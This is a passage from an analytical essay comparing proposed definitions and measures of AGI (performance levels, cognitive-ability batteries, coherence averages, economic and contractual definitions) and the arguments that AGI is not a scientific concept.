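*Position: Levels of AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) reviews nine earlier definitions and replaces the single threshold with a grid, much as engineers grade self-driving cars by level. One side of the grid is performance, or how well a system does a task. The other is generality, which is either narrow, for systems that do a clearly limited set of tasks, or general, for systems that handle a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills.

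The lowest level of AI performance in Morris and colleagues' scheme, "Emerging", means equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person. "Competent" means at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults, "Expert" at least the 90th, and "Exceptional" at least the 99th. A "Superhuman" system outperforms everyone, and they define ASI as a general system at that level. A general system's level is the one it reaches on most cognitive tasks, even if it does better on a few. In September 2023, they judged that ChatGPT was Competent at short essays and simple programming but only Emerging at mathematics and most other tasks, which made it an "Emerging AGI".

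The grid helps clarify disputes about whether AGI has arrived. Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig argued in 2023 that language models already were AGI, and Morris and colleagues place that claim at the Emerging level. They place Legg's older definition, a machine that can do the cognitive tasks people typically can, at Competent, and the OpenAI Charter's at Exceptional. People who disagree may therefore be using thresholds three levels apart. Morris and colleagues also leave autonomy out of their definition and grade it separately, from a tool that a person fully controls to an independent agent. A very capable system that always waits for instructions could count as AGI under their definition, but not under the Charter's.

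The reference class is harder to defend. Above the Emerging level, it consists of adults who have the relevant skill, so a machine's English prose is compared only with that of people who are literate and fluent in English. This restriction seems right, since otherwise anyone who knew a few phrases of Finnish would rank in the top few per cent of humanity at the language. But it means that the reference class changes with every task. If the tasks include radiology, contract law and programming, nobody reaches the median of skilled adults on most of them, and a "Competent AGI" would have a far broader range of skills than any human being. If the tasks are limited to things every adult does, such as following a story or planning a trip, many ordinary people would reach that level.

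Even Morris and colleagues have trouble applying the rule. They rate the image generator DALL-E 2 as Expert because its pictures are better than most people could draw. But their own standard is a comparison with people who can draw, and drawing better than most adults is poor evidence of being in the top tenth of illustrators.

They deliberately propose no benchmark. They leave open which tasks one should include, whether any tasks are compulsory, and what share a system must pass. Their definition requires "most" tasks, but when they discuss testing they expect the share to be very high, though probably not 100 per cent. A system that matched the median skilled adult on 60 per cent of the tasks would meet the definition but fall short of the share they expect a test to require. They want a living benchmark to which testers keep adding tasks. Testers could refute a claim to AGI by finding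 things that people can typically do and the system can't, but they could confirm one only provisionally.

Critics have found other gaps in the framework. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel grade generality as well as performance in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025). *Defining AI Agents* (2026) reports that they object to treating generality as a choice between "narrow" and "general", and that they propose five levels based on the breadth of tasks a system has mastered. Aguilera Briones points out that the framework was written by employees of a company whose products it would grade, and that there is no fixed procedure for changing the levels or the choice of benchmarks.

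### A profile instead of a level

In March 2026, Google DeepMind published a more detailed proposal, *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), whose co-authors include Morris and Legg. It replaces the unspecified range of tasks with ten mental faculties taken from psychology and neuroscience. Eight are basic: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowing and controlling one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine the basic ones.

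To evaluate a system, researchers would give it several tasks for each faculty, in varied formats and with the questions kept private. An independent party would check both the tasks and the results. A large sample of people would do the same tasks under the same conditions, and the researchers would calculate the percentage of people the system outperforms on each faculty. The result would be a profile of ten percentiles, one for each faculty.

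The 2026 scale replaces skilled adults as the reference class with a demographically representative sample of adults who have at least an upper secondary education, roughly a high-school diploma. This keeps the reference class the same for every task, but it also lowers the standard for specialist knowledge. A system that answers questions about drug interactions better than 99 per cent of people who finished school but worse than most pharmacists would be near the top of the 2026 scale and below Competent on the 2023 scale.

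Burnell and colleagues describe a system that beats the human median on all ten faculties as likely to do well in many real situations. If the faculties were unrelated, only about one person in a thousand would meet this standard. The real share must be larger, because people who are good at one mental task tend to be good at others. Most people would still fall below the median on at least one faculty, so a machine that met the standard would have more even abilities than most of the people it was compared with.

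Nobody has yet reported a full profile of this kind for a real system. The three in the paper are hypothetical because Burnell and colleagues think existing benchmarks are not good enough. Few good tests cover attention, learning, metacognition or social cognition, and many of the good tests that exist are public, so a model may have seen the answers in training. Burnell and colleagues also acknowledge that the link between the ten faculties and practical work still needs evidence. For example, they expect a system that can't plan to fail at long tasks, but researchers still need to test this.

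Burnell and colleagues have no neat solution to the problem of how to treat tools when comparing AI with people. A commercial AI system consists of a model and a harness, the software that controls what information the model receives and retains and what actions it can take. They would test the whole system, since that is what people use and outsiders often can't separate the parts. They admit that this resembles concluding that someone has become more intelligent because they now have a calculator. If a test of historical knowledge allows internet searches, it no longer measures memory. They suggest giving the human participants the same tools, which makes the comparison fair, though the test still doesn't measure memory.

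### Borrowing from intelligence tests

Psychologists have spent over a century giving people batteries of mental tests and studying which scores correlate. The Cattell–Horn–Carroll model summarises the results as a hierarchy, with general intelligence at the top, broad abilities such as reasoning and processing speed in the middle, and many narrow abilities, such as remembering which word went with which picture, at the bottom. Most major IQ tests now follow the model.

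*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) applies the Cattell–Horn–Carroll model to machines. Its 33 authors include Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of it, and Kevin McGrew, a psychologist who helped develop the model. The paper defines AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds the "cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". It scores an AI on ten broad abilities, each worth 10 per cent, and a total of 100 per cent means AGI.

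| Ability (10 points each) | Example of a task | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Say what happens when a glass bottle falls on concrete | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Find the warranty period in a document | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Solve a problem in geometry or calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Work out an unstated sorting rule from feedback | 0 | 7 |
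| Working memory | Add a number to a list, then reverse the list | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Recall a grocery list from an earlier conversation | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List many uses for a pencil; avoid inventing facts | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Recognise a shape after it has been rotated | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Say which of two notes is higher | 0 | 6 |
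| Speed | React to a picture as quickly as possible | 3 | 3 |
| Total | | 27 | 57 |

Each ability has several parts, each worth a fixed number of points. In on-the-spot reasoning, GPT-5 got full marks for deduction, planning and understanding what other people believe. It got half marks for induction (finding the rule behind a pattern) and no marks for the sorting task. Both models scored zero on every part of long-term memory storage. Hendrycks and colleagues compare this to amnesia, because a user has to explain everything again in each new conversation.

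The definition specifies tasks but no fixed dataset or automatic scoring. Anyone can examine a system by hand, using the best tests available at the time. Hendrycks and colleagues treat a good result on any particular dataset as necessary but usually not sufficient, and they advise rephrasing questions in case a company has trained its model on the originals. This makes the definition harder to game than an ordinary benchmark, but different examiners could arrive at different scores. Hendrycks and colleagues accept this and leave readers to decide whether a given examiner's judgement is reasonable.

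The definition's human baseline is also weaker than it appears. Burnell and colleagues list the definition among efforts that lack robust comparisons with human performance. Hendrycks and colleagues say that 100 per cent represents a "highly proficient" person who has mastered everything tested, which is more than a college degree implies. The sample questions include the shape of the sulfur tetrafluoride molecule and the role of Iran's Guardian Council. Many well-educated adults would miss both, and many would struggle with the calculus, so a typical graduate might not reach 100 per cent.

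Hendrycks and colleagues also acknowledge that their examples are in English and assume a particular culture, that the knowledge questions cover only some subjects, and that the battery leaves out physical skills. Equal weights are one reasonable choice among several. They recommend reporting all ten scores because the total can mislead. A system with 90 per cent overall but no long-term memory storage would be severely impaired. The newest result on the project's web page is GPT-5's 57 per cent. That model came out in August 2025, so its score is poor evidence about the systems of late 2026.

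### Does a human test work on a machine?

The main objection to this approach, which also applies to number series, is that a test validated on people may measure something else in a machine. Repeating a list of digits backwards is an informative task because people who do well at it also tend to do well at many other things, including reasoning. Psychologists established this correlation by testing people, and it may depend on facts about human brains, such as the small number of items anyone can hold in mind at once.

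Speed is an even clearer case, because a person's reaction time reflects their nervous system, while an AI system's also depends on its hardware and network connection. Burnell and colleagues therefore don't include processing speed among their ten faculties, though they would still measure it. Hendrycks and colleagues give it a tenth of the total score. If the company that runs a model bought faster computers, the model could come closer to AGI by their definition without any change in what it knows or can work out.

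Morris and colleagues wrote in 2023 that researchers must check whether psychological tests are suitable for computers before using them, because many may lack construct validity there. GPT-5's scores give a reason to doubt that they are suitable. The model had full marks in mathematics and none in storing new memories, and the few people with a profile like that have usually suffered brain damage. Since a machine can so easily have one ability without the other, one can't assume that a good score in one predicts the same things as it does in a person. Whether scores on different tests rise and fall together across many AI systems is a separate statistical question.

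A defender can reply that the battery works well as a checklist. Remembering yesterday's conversation is a useful thing that adults can do, and a machine either can or can't do it, however it works inside. I think this reply succeeds, but it means that passing an item is evidence only about that item and others very like it. People want to call a machine generally intelligent because they expect it to cope with tasks that nobody has tested, and that inference requires connections between abilities that psychologists have shown only in people.

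Even a checklist needs rules about what counts as doing the task. Hendrycks and colleagues use the term "capability contortions" for cases where a system uses a strength to compensate for a weakness. A model that can't store memories may reread its entire history with a user each time, using a long context window (the amount of text it can take in at once). A model that misremembers facts may look them up. They consider these workarounds inefficient or brittle, and think they make a system look more general than it is. Burnell and colleagues would test the whole system with its built-in tools, so they could give it much more credit. People also keep diaries and look things up, and we don't usually say they are faking an ability, but someone who had to reread their whole diary before every conversation would have a memory problem.

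### Adding up the abilities

Suppose a machine scores 90 per cent on nine abilities and 0 per cent on the tenth. The arithmetic mean, or ordinary average, is 81 per cent, which sounds close to AGI. The geometric mean, the tenth root of the ten scores multiplied together, is 0 per cent because one score is zero. The choice between them depends on whether strength in one ability can make up for weakness in another or whether every ability is essential.

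Hendrycks and colleagues are inconsistent about this. They compare the mind to an engine limited by its weakest component, yet they calculate the total by simple addition. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, tries to remedy this with a family of averages. Write each ability's score as a number *s* between 0 and 1. For a chosen number *p*, the average is

A(p) = ((s₁^p + s₂^p + … + s₁₀^p) / 10)^(1/p)

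When *p* is 1, this is the arithmetic mean. As *p* falls, low scores pull the result down more. At −1 it is the harmonic mean, which low scores dominate. The formula doesn't work at exactly 0, where Fourati uses the geometric mean instead. Since he sees no single correct value of *p*, he averages over the whole range:

Coherence score = ½ ∫ A(p) dp, from p = −1 to p = 1

Fourati starts from a total of 58 per cent for GPT-5, one point more than the sum of the scores in the table. GPT-5's average falls to 50 per cent when *p* is 0.5, 16 per cent when *p* is 0, and practically zero when *p* is −0.5 or lower. Its coherence score is 24 per cent. GPT-4 scores 27 per cent by simple averaging and has a coherence score of 7 per cent. A machine that was perfect at nine abilities but had no long-term memory storage would score 90 per cent by simple averaging, but its coherence score would be only about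 38 per cent.

GPT-5's geometric mean should be 0, because one of its ten scores is 0. It comes out at 16 per cent because Fourati replaces every zero with one millionth to keep the calculation stable. This choice changes the geometric mean substantially, although he calls the value too small to affect the scores. The tenth root of a millionth is about a quarter, and using a trillionth instead would lower the geometric mean to about 4 per cent. The coherence score barely depends on this choice and would still be about 22 per cent with a true zero.

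The formula is also very sensitive to changes in a single very low score. Fourati imagines a successor to GPT-5 that scores 30 per cent instead of zero on long-term memory storage and is otherwise identical. The simple average rises only from 58 to 61 per cent. Putting the new scores into his formula gives a coherence score of about 55 per cent, more than twice the old one. Fourati sees this as a virtue, because fixing a bottleneck should matter more than improving a strength. That is reasonable if the zero was accurate. But a zero in memory storage depends partly on whether notes and long context windows count as memory, and with this formula, the answer to that question could move a system halfway up the scale.

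Fourati compares the coherence score with results on hard reasoning tests as evidence that the score measures something real. Two versions of GPT-5 scored 10 and 18 per cent on ARC-AGI-2, which is closer to the model's coherence score of 24 per cent than to 58 per cent. GPT-4 scored 6 per cent on another difficult benchmark, close to its coherence score of 7 per cent. This is weak support because it involves only two models, and because a percentage of puzzles solved is not in the same unit as an average over mental abilities. Results on an easier set of puzzles would have matched the 58 per cent just as well.

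The same choice of average comes up within each ability. GPT-5's score of 70 per cent for on-the-spot reasoning is a weighted sum of its scores on five parts, one of which is zero. Fourati calculates that a weighted geometric mean would be 19 per cent and an unweighted one 5 per cent. He therefore considers even 24 per cent optimistic. He accepts that no single number can capture intelligence and recommends publishing the simple average and the coherence score together. Publishing both is sensible for describing a system, but anyone who needs a yes-or-no answer still has to choose a formula and a passing mark.

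### Paid work

Economic definitions avoid the question of which mental abilities matter by using tasks that employers already pay for. In *Human-Level Artificial Intelligence? Be Serious!* (2005), the AI researcher Nils Nilsson proposed replacing the Turing test with an "employment test". To pass, machines would have to perform the jobs that people ordinarily do, and the fraction of those jobs that they could do acceptably would measure progress. This compares machines, job by job, with the people who hold those jobs. Nilsson argued for general systems that could learn a new job through education, as a person does, rather than a separate program for each occupation.

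The OpenAI Charter sets a higher standard for each task, since the machine must outperform people rather than do acceptable work, but it requires this for only "most" economically valuable work. It also does not specify how the machine must acquire its skills, so a company could in principle meet the definition with thousands of specialised programs behind a single interface, which Nilsson hoped to avoid.

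Morris and colleagues like the Charter's focus on results and agree that economic value is a possible measure. They doubt that it covers everything we mean by intelligence, because some of what we value, such as artistic creativity or emotional intelligence, may have no well-defined price. They also want a definition to depend on what a system could do, whether or not anyone uses it. Ethical objections, public distaste or laws, such as licensing rules for doctors, may keep a machine out of a job it is intelligent enough to do.

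Automation also changes the standard when AGI is defined by economically valuable work. When machines take over a kind of work, its price usually falls, and so does its share of all economically valuable work. If translation became almost free, the ability to translate perfectly would count for little under the definition. A machine could keep improving while the remaining valuable work was, by definition, whatever it still couldn't do. A tester could avoid this by using the jobs and wages of a fixed year, but would then have to justify the choice of year.

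For several years, a great deal of money depended on the Charter's definition. Microsoft invested in OpenAI in 2019 under an agreement that gave it rights only to technology developed before AGI. The contract later became an exhibit in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Sam Altman, and it defined AGI in nearly the same words as the Charter, according to *Microsoft and OpenAI’s definition of AGI was just revealed* (TechYes, 2026). The terms changed several times after 2019, as Willison recounts in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (2026).

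In December 2024, the news site The Information reported that the companies had agreed on a more concrete criterion in 2023. OpenAI would have achieved AGI only once its systems could generate the maximum profits to which its earliest investors were entitled, about $100 billion in total. The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns* describes the profit requirement as an addition to the Charter's wording, so the systems would also have had to outperform people.

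An accountant can check a profit figure once the money has come in, but profit is a poor measure of intelligence. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that the iPhone has earned billions without being intelligent. Conversely, if five companies built equally brilliant machines, competition might keep prices so low that none of them made much profit. OpenAI was losing money at the time and expected no annual profit before 2029, so even a machine that everyone agreed was AGI might have taken years to qualify. The figure makes more sense as a way to protect investors, who wanted their returns before OpenAI could declare AGI and cut Microsoft off.

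The companies changed the procedure in October 2025. OpenAI could still declare AGI, but an independent panel of experts would have to verify it, and Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods until the panel verified AGI or until 2030, whichever came first. In a joint statement in February 2026, the companies said that the contractual definition and the process were unchanged. Two months later, they dropped the clause. Microsoft (2026) announced that OpenAI would keep sharing revenue with it until 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", and that its licence to OpenAI's models would last until 2032. According to someone familiar with Microsoft's position, cited in The Irish Times article *OpenAI and Microsoft loosen ties in revised AI deal* (2026), the company had given up exclusivity in return for certainty and no longer had to fear that OpenAI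 would trigger the clause.

The trouble OpenAI and Microsoft had in defining AGI doesn't prove that a precise definition is impossible. A declaration of AGI would have freed OpenAI and ended Microsoft's access, so the companies wanted different verdicts and would have found any definition hard to apply. Still, even with good lawyers and billions of dollars at stake, they tried a profit target and a panel before settling on fixed dates. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft call AGI pointless* notes that Altman had called AGI "not a super useful term" in August 2025. He and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, have since set a goal of building a fully autonomous AI researcher by March 2028, and they say they will define what that means when the time comes.

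## The case that AGI is not a scientific concept

Altman complained that "AGI" isn't a useful term. Some researchers go further and say the term doesn't refer to anything science could study, however carefully someone defines it. They argue that "human level" isn't a fixed standard, that no intelligence is general, that ranking minds on one scale brings in values and a history of discrimination, and that people with different interests will never agree on what the term means. A reader can accept any one of these arguments and reject the rest.

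### "Human level" is not a fixed standard

The competing reference classes show that "as good as a human" doesn't specify a particular level. Majumdar adds that nobody has settled which tasks to compare, how to combine the results, or how much time and equipment each side may use. He calls "human-level intelligence" a sociological comparison that can't serve as a definition.

His own definition leaves humans out. It defines AGI relative to four things: a family of tasks, a probability distribution for how often each task comes up, a way of scoring, and a budget of time, data, computing power and tools. A machine qualifies if it meets nine conditions. For example, it must pass nearly all tasks drawn from the distribution, improve at new tasks after practising on others, manage combinations of tasks it can do separately, and accurately estimate its chance of success.

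Majumdar proves that the same machine can be AGI under one distribution of tasks and not under another. The proof compares a world that contains only a task the machine does well with a world that contains only a task it does badly. This argument is almost too easy, because if a distribution may consist of a single task, a chess program can satisfy the condition about breadth when the only task is chess.

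Majumdar also proves that a change in the mix of tasks can stop a machine from qualifying as AGI. Suppose the definition lets a machine fail 5 per cent of its tasks, and 6 per cent of the mix is replaced with a task it can't do. The machine now fails at least 6 per cent and no longer qualifies. The theorem only covers changes larger than the failure rate that the definition tolerates, though Majumdar says that "arbitrarily small" changes can have this effect. A machine that fails less often than the definition allows will still qualify after a small enough change, which is nearly the opposite of what his abstract suggests. For example, a machine that fails 1 per cent of its tasks would still qualify after any change to less than 4 per cent of the mix.

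Majumdar's last result is that no computable procedure can certify AGI without error. He infers this from Rice's theorem, by which no program can examine the code of every other program and always determine correctly whether it has a given property of behaviour. He also infers that plans for an AI to improve itself while checking that it is still general are ill-posed. The inference is doubtful, because Rice's theorem depends on programs that may run forever. His agents have fixed budgets, so a tester can run one until its budget runs out and see what it did. A useful certificate also does not have to be infallible for all possible programs. Testing a machine on a thousand randomly drawn tasks would show its failure rate to within a percentage point or two.

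Majumdar is right that a claim about AGI is incomplete until someone names the tasks, the scoring and the budget, but people can name them. A hybrid car may use less fuel than a diesel in town and more on the motorway, so regulators specify a standard driving cycle, and people still treat fuel consumption as scientific. People can also fix the standard of comparison. Horses vary in strength, but James Watt set one horsepower at 33,000 foot-pounds of work per minute, which is more than most horses can sustain all day. Morris and colleagues similarly chose skilled adults as their reference class.

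Horsepower was easier to define than "human level" because Watt needed only one number for one quantity. A definition of "human level" needs a number for each ability and a rule for combining them, and Fourati showed that changing the rule can cut GPT-5's score by more than half. A technical definition could also mislead the public. *The easiest way to achieve artificial general intelligence*, an essay from the online education company DeepLearning.AI, warns that most people will not know about the new definition. If researchers defined sentience as narrowly as a robot's recognising itself in a mirror, and the media then reported success, readers would think that machines had become sentient in the ordinary sense. People who read that AGI has arrived likewise expect something like a person, whereas car buyers understand that horsepower is only a unit of power.

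### No intelligence is general

Majumdar also says that people would fail a formal test of generality, because they are good at what their surroundings demand but very bad at other tasks, such as large-scale arithmetic. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning and formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, has made this his main objection. Fast Company's *Is the quest for artificial general intelligence misguided?* (2025) quotes him as saying that human generality is "simply an illusion", since we can only think of problems we can grasp. People would therefore never notice that they fail at any problems they cannot formulate.

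Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, including LeCun, make the case at greater length in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026). They think that we call Magnus Carlsen, perhaps the best chess player ever, good at chess because we compare him with other humans, who are bad at it, and that we call ourselves general for the same reason. A competent programmer can write a program that plays better than he does without much trouble. Evolution made us good at walking, seeing and dealing with one another, which are hard for computers, but left us poor at many things that are easy for them.

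Simple counting supports them. If a brain can store 10^15 bits, it can be in at most 2^(10^15) states, so it can embody at most that many ways of answering questions. A yes-or-no question that depends on only 60 yes-or-no facts has 2^60, or about 10^18, possible cases, and therefore about 2^(10^18) possible sets of answers. Nearly all of these are beyond any brain or any computer of similar size.

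Goldfeder and colleagues also appeal to the "no free lunch" theorems, which David Wolpert and William Macready published in 1997. These concern an algorithm that looks for a good solution by trying candidates one at a time, seeing how well each does, and choosing the next accordingly. Let *d* be the list of results it has seen after *m* different tries, and let *f* be a problem, meaning a way of assigning a result to every candidate. For any two algorithms *a* and *b*,

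Σ P(d | f, m, a) = Σ P(d | f, m, b), summed over all possible problems f.

All algorithms do equally well on average across all possible problems, so one that moves towards better results does no better than one that moves towards worse results.

Wolpert proved similar theorems about learning from examples, and a small case shows why they hold. Three lamps are each on or off, which gives eight patterns. A learner sees the first two lamps and predicts the third. Whatever it sees, two patterns match, one with the third lamp on and one with it off, so every prediction rule is right in exactly four of the eight patterns.

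| Rule for the third lamp | All eight patterns equally likely | "All on" and "all off" each three times as likely as any other pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Same as the second lamp | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| Opposite of the second lamp | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| Always on | 1/2 | 1/2 |

The usual reply, given in the last column, is that the theorems assume all problems count equally, and that some rules are better than others once some patterns are more common. In the real world, objects mostly stay where they are, similar causes have similar effects, and tomorrow is usually like today. Almost every problem in the theorems' average is a random table of answers with no pattern to find. Being unable to learn such a table is not a defect, since nobody can do it and nobody would benefit from it. AIXI can score highest on Legg and Hutter's measure only because the measure gives some environments more weight than others.

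The theorems therefore rule out a machine that is better than others at everything conceivable, but very few people mean that by AGI. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, made roughly this point when he replied that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* reports that Hassabis called him "just plain incorrect". Goldfeder and colleagues recount that Hassabis also claimed brains are general in the way a Turing machine is, because they could learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. This claim helps his side less, since a cheap laptop is general in the same idealised sense and nobody thinks that makes it intelligent. Goldfeder and colleagues are right to answer that real brains have little time and memory.

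Goldfeder and colleagues also make a more practical argument, that breadth reduces performance. They restate the no-free-lunch theorem as a claim about energy: a system that uses its limited energy on a few tasks will beat one that spreads it over infinitely many. This differs from the original theorem, in which Wolpert and Macready count only the number of tries, so their result would hold even for an algorithm with unlimited energy. Whether breadth reduces performance depends on whether the tasks have something in common. Goldfeder and colleagues accept that learning several related tasks together can help, while unrelated ones can interfere. They doubt that an AI that both predicts protein structures and folds laundry could match a specialist at either, unless it contained specialised parts. But an AI with specialised parts is still a single system that can do both jobs, which may be what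 matters to an employer or a regulator.

Goldfeder and colleagues propose to replace AGI with "superhuman adaptable intelligence". A system with this intelligence could learn to outperform people at any task people can do, and could also learn useful tasks that people can't. They would measure it by how fast the system learns. This avoids the word "general", but testers would still have to choose which tasks the system should learn, and the proposal doesn't define "useful". Goldfeder and colleagues hold other definitions to a stricter standard. They reject the OpenAI Charter's definition both because it is limited to economically valuable work, and so isn't truly general, and because nobody could assess it. The first objection is weak, because "general" doesn't have to mean "covering everything". A general hospital, for example, doesn't treat every disease.

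### Ranking minds on one scale

Emily Bender, a linguist, and Alex Hanna, director of research at the Distributed AI Research Institute, object to the idea of general intelligence itself. In *'Foolhardy at best, and deceptive and dangerous at worst'*, an extract from their book *The AI Con* (2025), they call the project of identifying general intelligence "inherently racist and ableist to its core", because people have used the promise of measuring it to justify inequality for more than a century.

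Their main example is a 2023 paper in which Sébastien Bubeck and other Microsoft researchers announced that GPT-4 showed "sparks" of AGI. An early version cited a 1994 Wall Street Journal editorial, signed by 52 psychologists, for its definition of intelligence. The psychologist Linda Gottfredson wrote the editorial to defend *The Bell Curve*, a book that attributes differences in intelligence between racial groups mostly to genes. Bubeck and his co-authors removed the citation and the definition when Bender and Hanna told them about the editorial's origins.

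In 1927 the US Supreme Court allowed Virginia to sterilise Carrie Buck, whom officials had classed as "feeble-minded" partly on the basis of an intelligence test. American states sterilised more than 60,000 people under similar eugenic laws. In "The TESCREAL Bundle" (2024), the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres connect this history to AGI by arguing that transhumanism, the movement to improve human beings through technology, grew out of eugenics, and that it and related movements inspired and funded the companies trying to build AGI. Julian Huxley, who popularised the word "transhumanism" in the 1950s, became president of the British Eugenics Society a few years later.

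A concept's bad origins don't show that it is empty. Francis Galton, who coined the word "eugenics", also introduced statistical correlation, which critics of IQ tests use too. Bender and Hanna also say that general intelligence can't be measured, but that is a separate claim, which depends partly on whether scores on different tests rise and fall together. The history does give a reason to look for hidden standards in definitions of AGI, and some are easy to find. Hendrycks and colleagues give a tenth of their total score to hearing. A deaf adult would lose most of those points, but that wouldn't mean she lacks general intelligence.

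Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart (2024), in *Unsocial Intelligence*, give a more careful version of the argument. They call intelligence a "thick" concept, one that both describes and evaluates, as "healthy" does. Anyone who defines such a concept has to decide what is worth having, and Blili-Hamelin and colleagues find such decisions throughout the definitions of AGI. Morris and colleagues leave out physical tasks without explaining why. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig wrote in 2023 that language models already had the most important parts of AGI. Those models were poor at arithmetic and often got facts wrong, so the claim implied that arithmetic and factual accuracy mattered less. Legg and Hutter equate intelligence with achieving goals, whatever the goals are. Someone else might count the ability to judge which goals are worth pursuing as part of intelligence, and a developer who took that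 view might build a machine that could object to its instructions.

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues argue that even the demand for a measurable definition favours some people over others. Large institutions use common measures to coordinate and automate their decisions, while people with less power sometimes resist those decisions by denying that the thing can be measured. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues don't consider it a flaw for a definition to contain values, but they want people to state those values openly and give more of those affected a say.

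Economists already handle unemployment, a value-laden quantity, in roughly this way. The standard definition covers people who have no work, are available for it and have recently looked for it. It leaves out those who have given up looking, and it counts someone with one hour of paid work a week as employed. Each of these choices reflects a view about whose situation should worry a government. The United States therefore publishes six measures, each with a public definition. In April 2020 it correctly reported unemployment as about 15 per cent on the usual measure and about 23 per cent on the broadest, which includes discouraged workers and people who can find only part-time work.

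AGI could be measured the way unemployment is, with the choices stated and several figures reported side by side. But AGI has no equivalent of a statistical office. Public bodies publish the rules for counting the unemployed and apply them year after year, whereas companies that sell AI systems have written several of the best-known definitions of AGI.

### A term that people have reasons to fight over

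*The Myth of AGI* (Hanna and Bender, 2025) starts from companies' influence over how AGI is defined. Hanna and Bender write that the definitions mostly suit the finances of the organisations trying to build AGI, or the beliefs of people who see it as a kind of salvation. In their view, the vagueness is useful because a vague promise can excuse almost anything. They cite Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, who dismissed worries about AI systems' emissions by saying that AGI would solve climate change. In NYU's *AGI's ETA*, Julian Togelius, a computer scientist at the university, calls AGI a convenient fiction.

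Researchers had their own reasons for using the term "AGI" before companies did. Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?* gives two accounts of why they adopted it. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, says they were trying to return to AI's original goal. Joanna Bryson, who was working in AI at the time, calls the term "a pejorative". She thinks it divided the field into people doing meaningful work and people supposedly wasting their time on narrow problems such as games, though work on games later helped advance machine intelligence.

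If the dispute is about interests and status, better evidence may never end it. The philosopher W. B. Gallie described disputes of this kind in "Essentially Contested Concepts" (1956), with art and democracy among his examples. People use such a concept to praise something that has several parts, and they can reasonably disagree about which parts matter most. Each side knows that others use the word differently and defends its own use against theirs. Two critics may agree on every fact about a painting and still disagree about whether it is art, without either misunderstanding the word.

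AGI fits much of this description, as Aguilera Briones's remarks on "intelligence" suggested. Gallie added two conditions to separate essentially contested concepts from confused ones. People who use the concept in rival ways must all look back to a shared example, and their rivalry must be likely to sustain or improve what that example achieved. The human mind could serve as the shared example. It is less clear whether the rivalry improves anything, though it has led people to test abilities that earlier benchmarks ignored, such as long-term memory. Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025), in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, point out that disagreement can be healthy, citing work which argues that continuing disputes about the concept of privacy allow it to adapt to new technology.

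A contested concept can still guide research. Evidence can show whether a machine has a given ability, and it can change people's minds about what matters, although it can't determine which ability they should value most. Mitchell is sceptical of many claims about AGI, but she ended a 2024 essay in *Science* by predicting that long-term scientific investigation, not media debates or lawsuits, would settle what the term means.

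A different reply is that a vague term can be clear enough to use while the thing it names is still far off. In June 2026 Geoffrey Irving, an AI safety researcher, compared AGI to the Bay Area. Nobody can say exactly where it begins, but someone driving there from far away knows which way to go. *Disagreement on AGI suggests it's near*, a post on the forum LessWrong, makes the same comparison with New York. A family planning a holiday there from far away knows the general direction, but as they get closer they have to decide whether they meant the state or the city, and then which theatre and which seats. The post concludes that people now argue so much about whether AGI has arrived because it is very close.

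The comparison shows that a vague destination can still guide a traveller, but the post's conclusion doesn't follow. People also argued about what machine intelligence meant when no machine was close to it, and explorers looking for El Dorado disagreed about where it was. The comparison also assumes that all the definitions lie in the same direction, like districts of one city. If a machine can come very close to meeting one definition while making little progress towards another, the definitions are separate destinations, and "towards AGI" is not a clear direction.

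The word "planet" has a better record. Astronomers made discoveries about planets without an agreed definition, much as people measured temperature before they could define it. For the Greeks, the word meant a wandering star and included the Sun and the Moon. Copernicus's followers dropped those two and added the Earth. Astronomers counted Ceres as a planet after its discovery in 1801, then reclassified it when they found many similar bodies nearby. The International Astronomical Union did not vote on a definition of planets in the solar system until 2006, after the discovery of an object about as large as Pluto, and some planetary scientists still reject that definition. Long before the vote, Kepler had worked out the laws of planetary motion, and in 1846 astronomers had found Neptune close to where calculations from the orbit of Uranus had placed it.

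Astronomers, however, had undisputed examples of planets, such as Jupiter. They also had a theory that didn't depend on how they defined "planet", because gravity acts on planets and dwarf planets in the same way. AGI researchers have no machine that everyone accepts as an example and no theory of comparable power, so for now they have to rely more on the definition than astronomers ever did.

### Dropping AGI as a goal

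Blili-Hamelin and colleagues (2025) argue that researchers should stop treating AGI as the field's guiding goal because the word makes several existing problems worse. They do not claim to have shown that a good definition is impossible. People who use the word seem to agree when they don't. It also encourages loose experiments, because a researcher with a vague hypothesis can interpret almost any result as support after the fact. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues want researchers to say openly when they are exploring and when they are testing a prediction they made beforehand.

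Blili-Hamelin and colleagues call another of these problems "generality debt", after the programmers' term "technical debt", which means shortcuts that cause more work later. A developer who promises a general system can put off deciding what it is for, who will use it and what would count as failure. They list eight things that AI researchers mean by generality, including the variety of tasks and data, and success on material the system hasn't seen before. They also report Gebru and Torres's objection that engineers test a bridge or a drug under the conditions in which people will use it, but if a company advertises a system for every environment, nobody knows which conditions to test.

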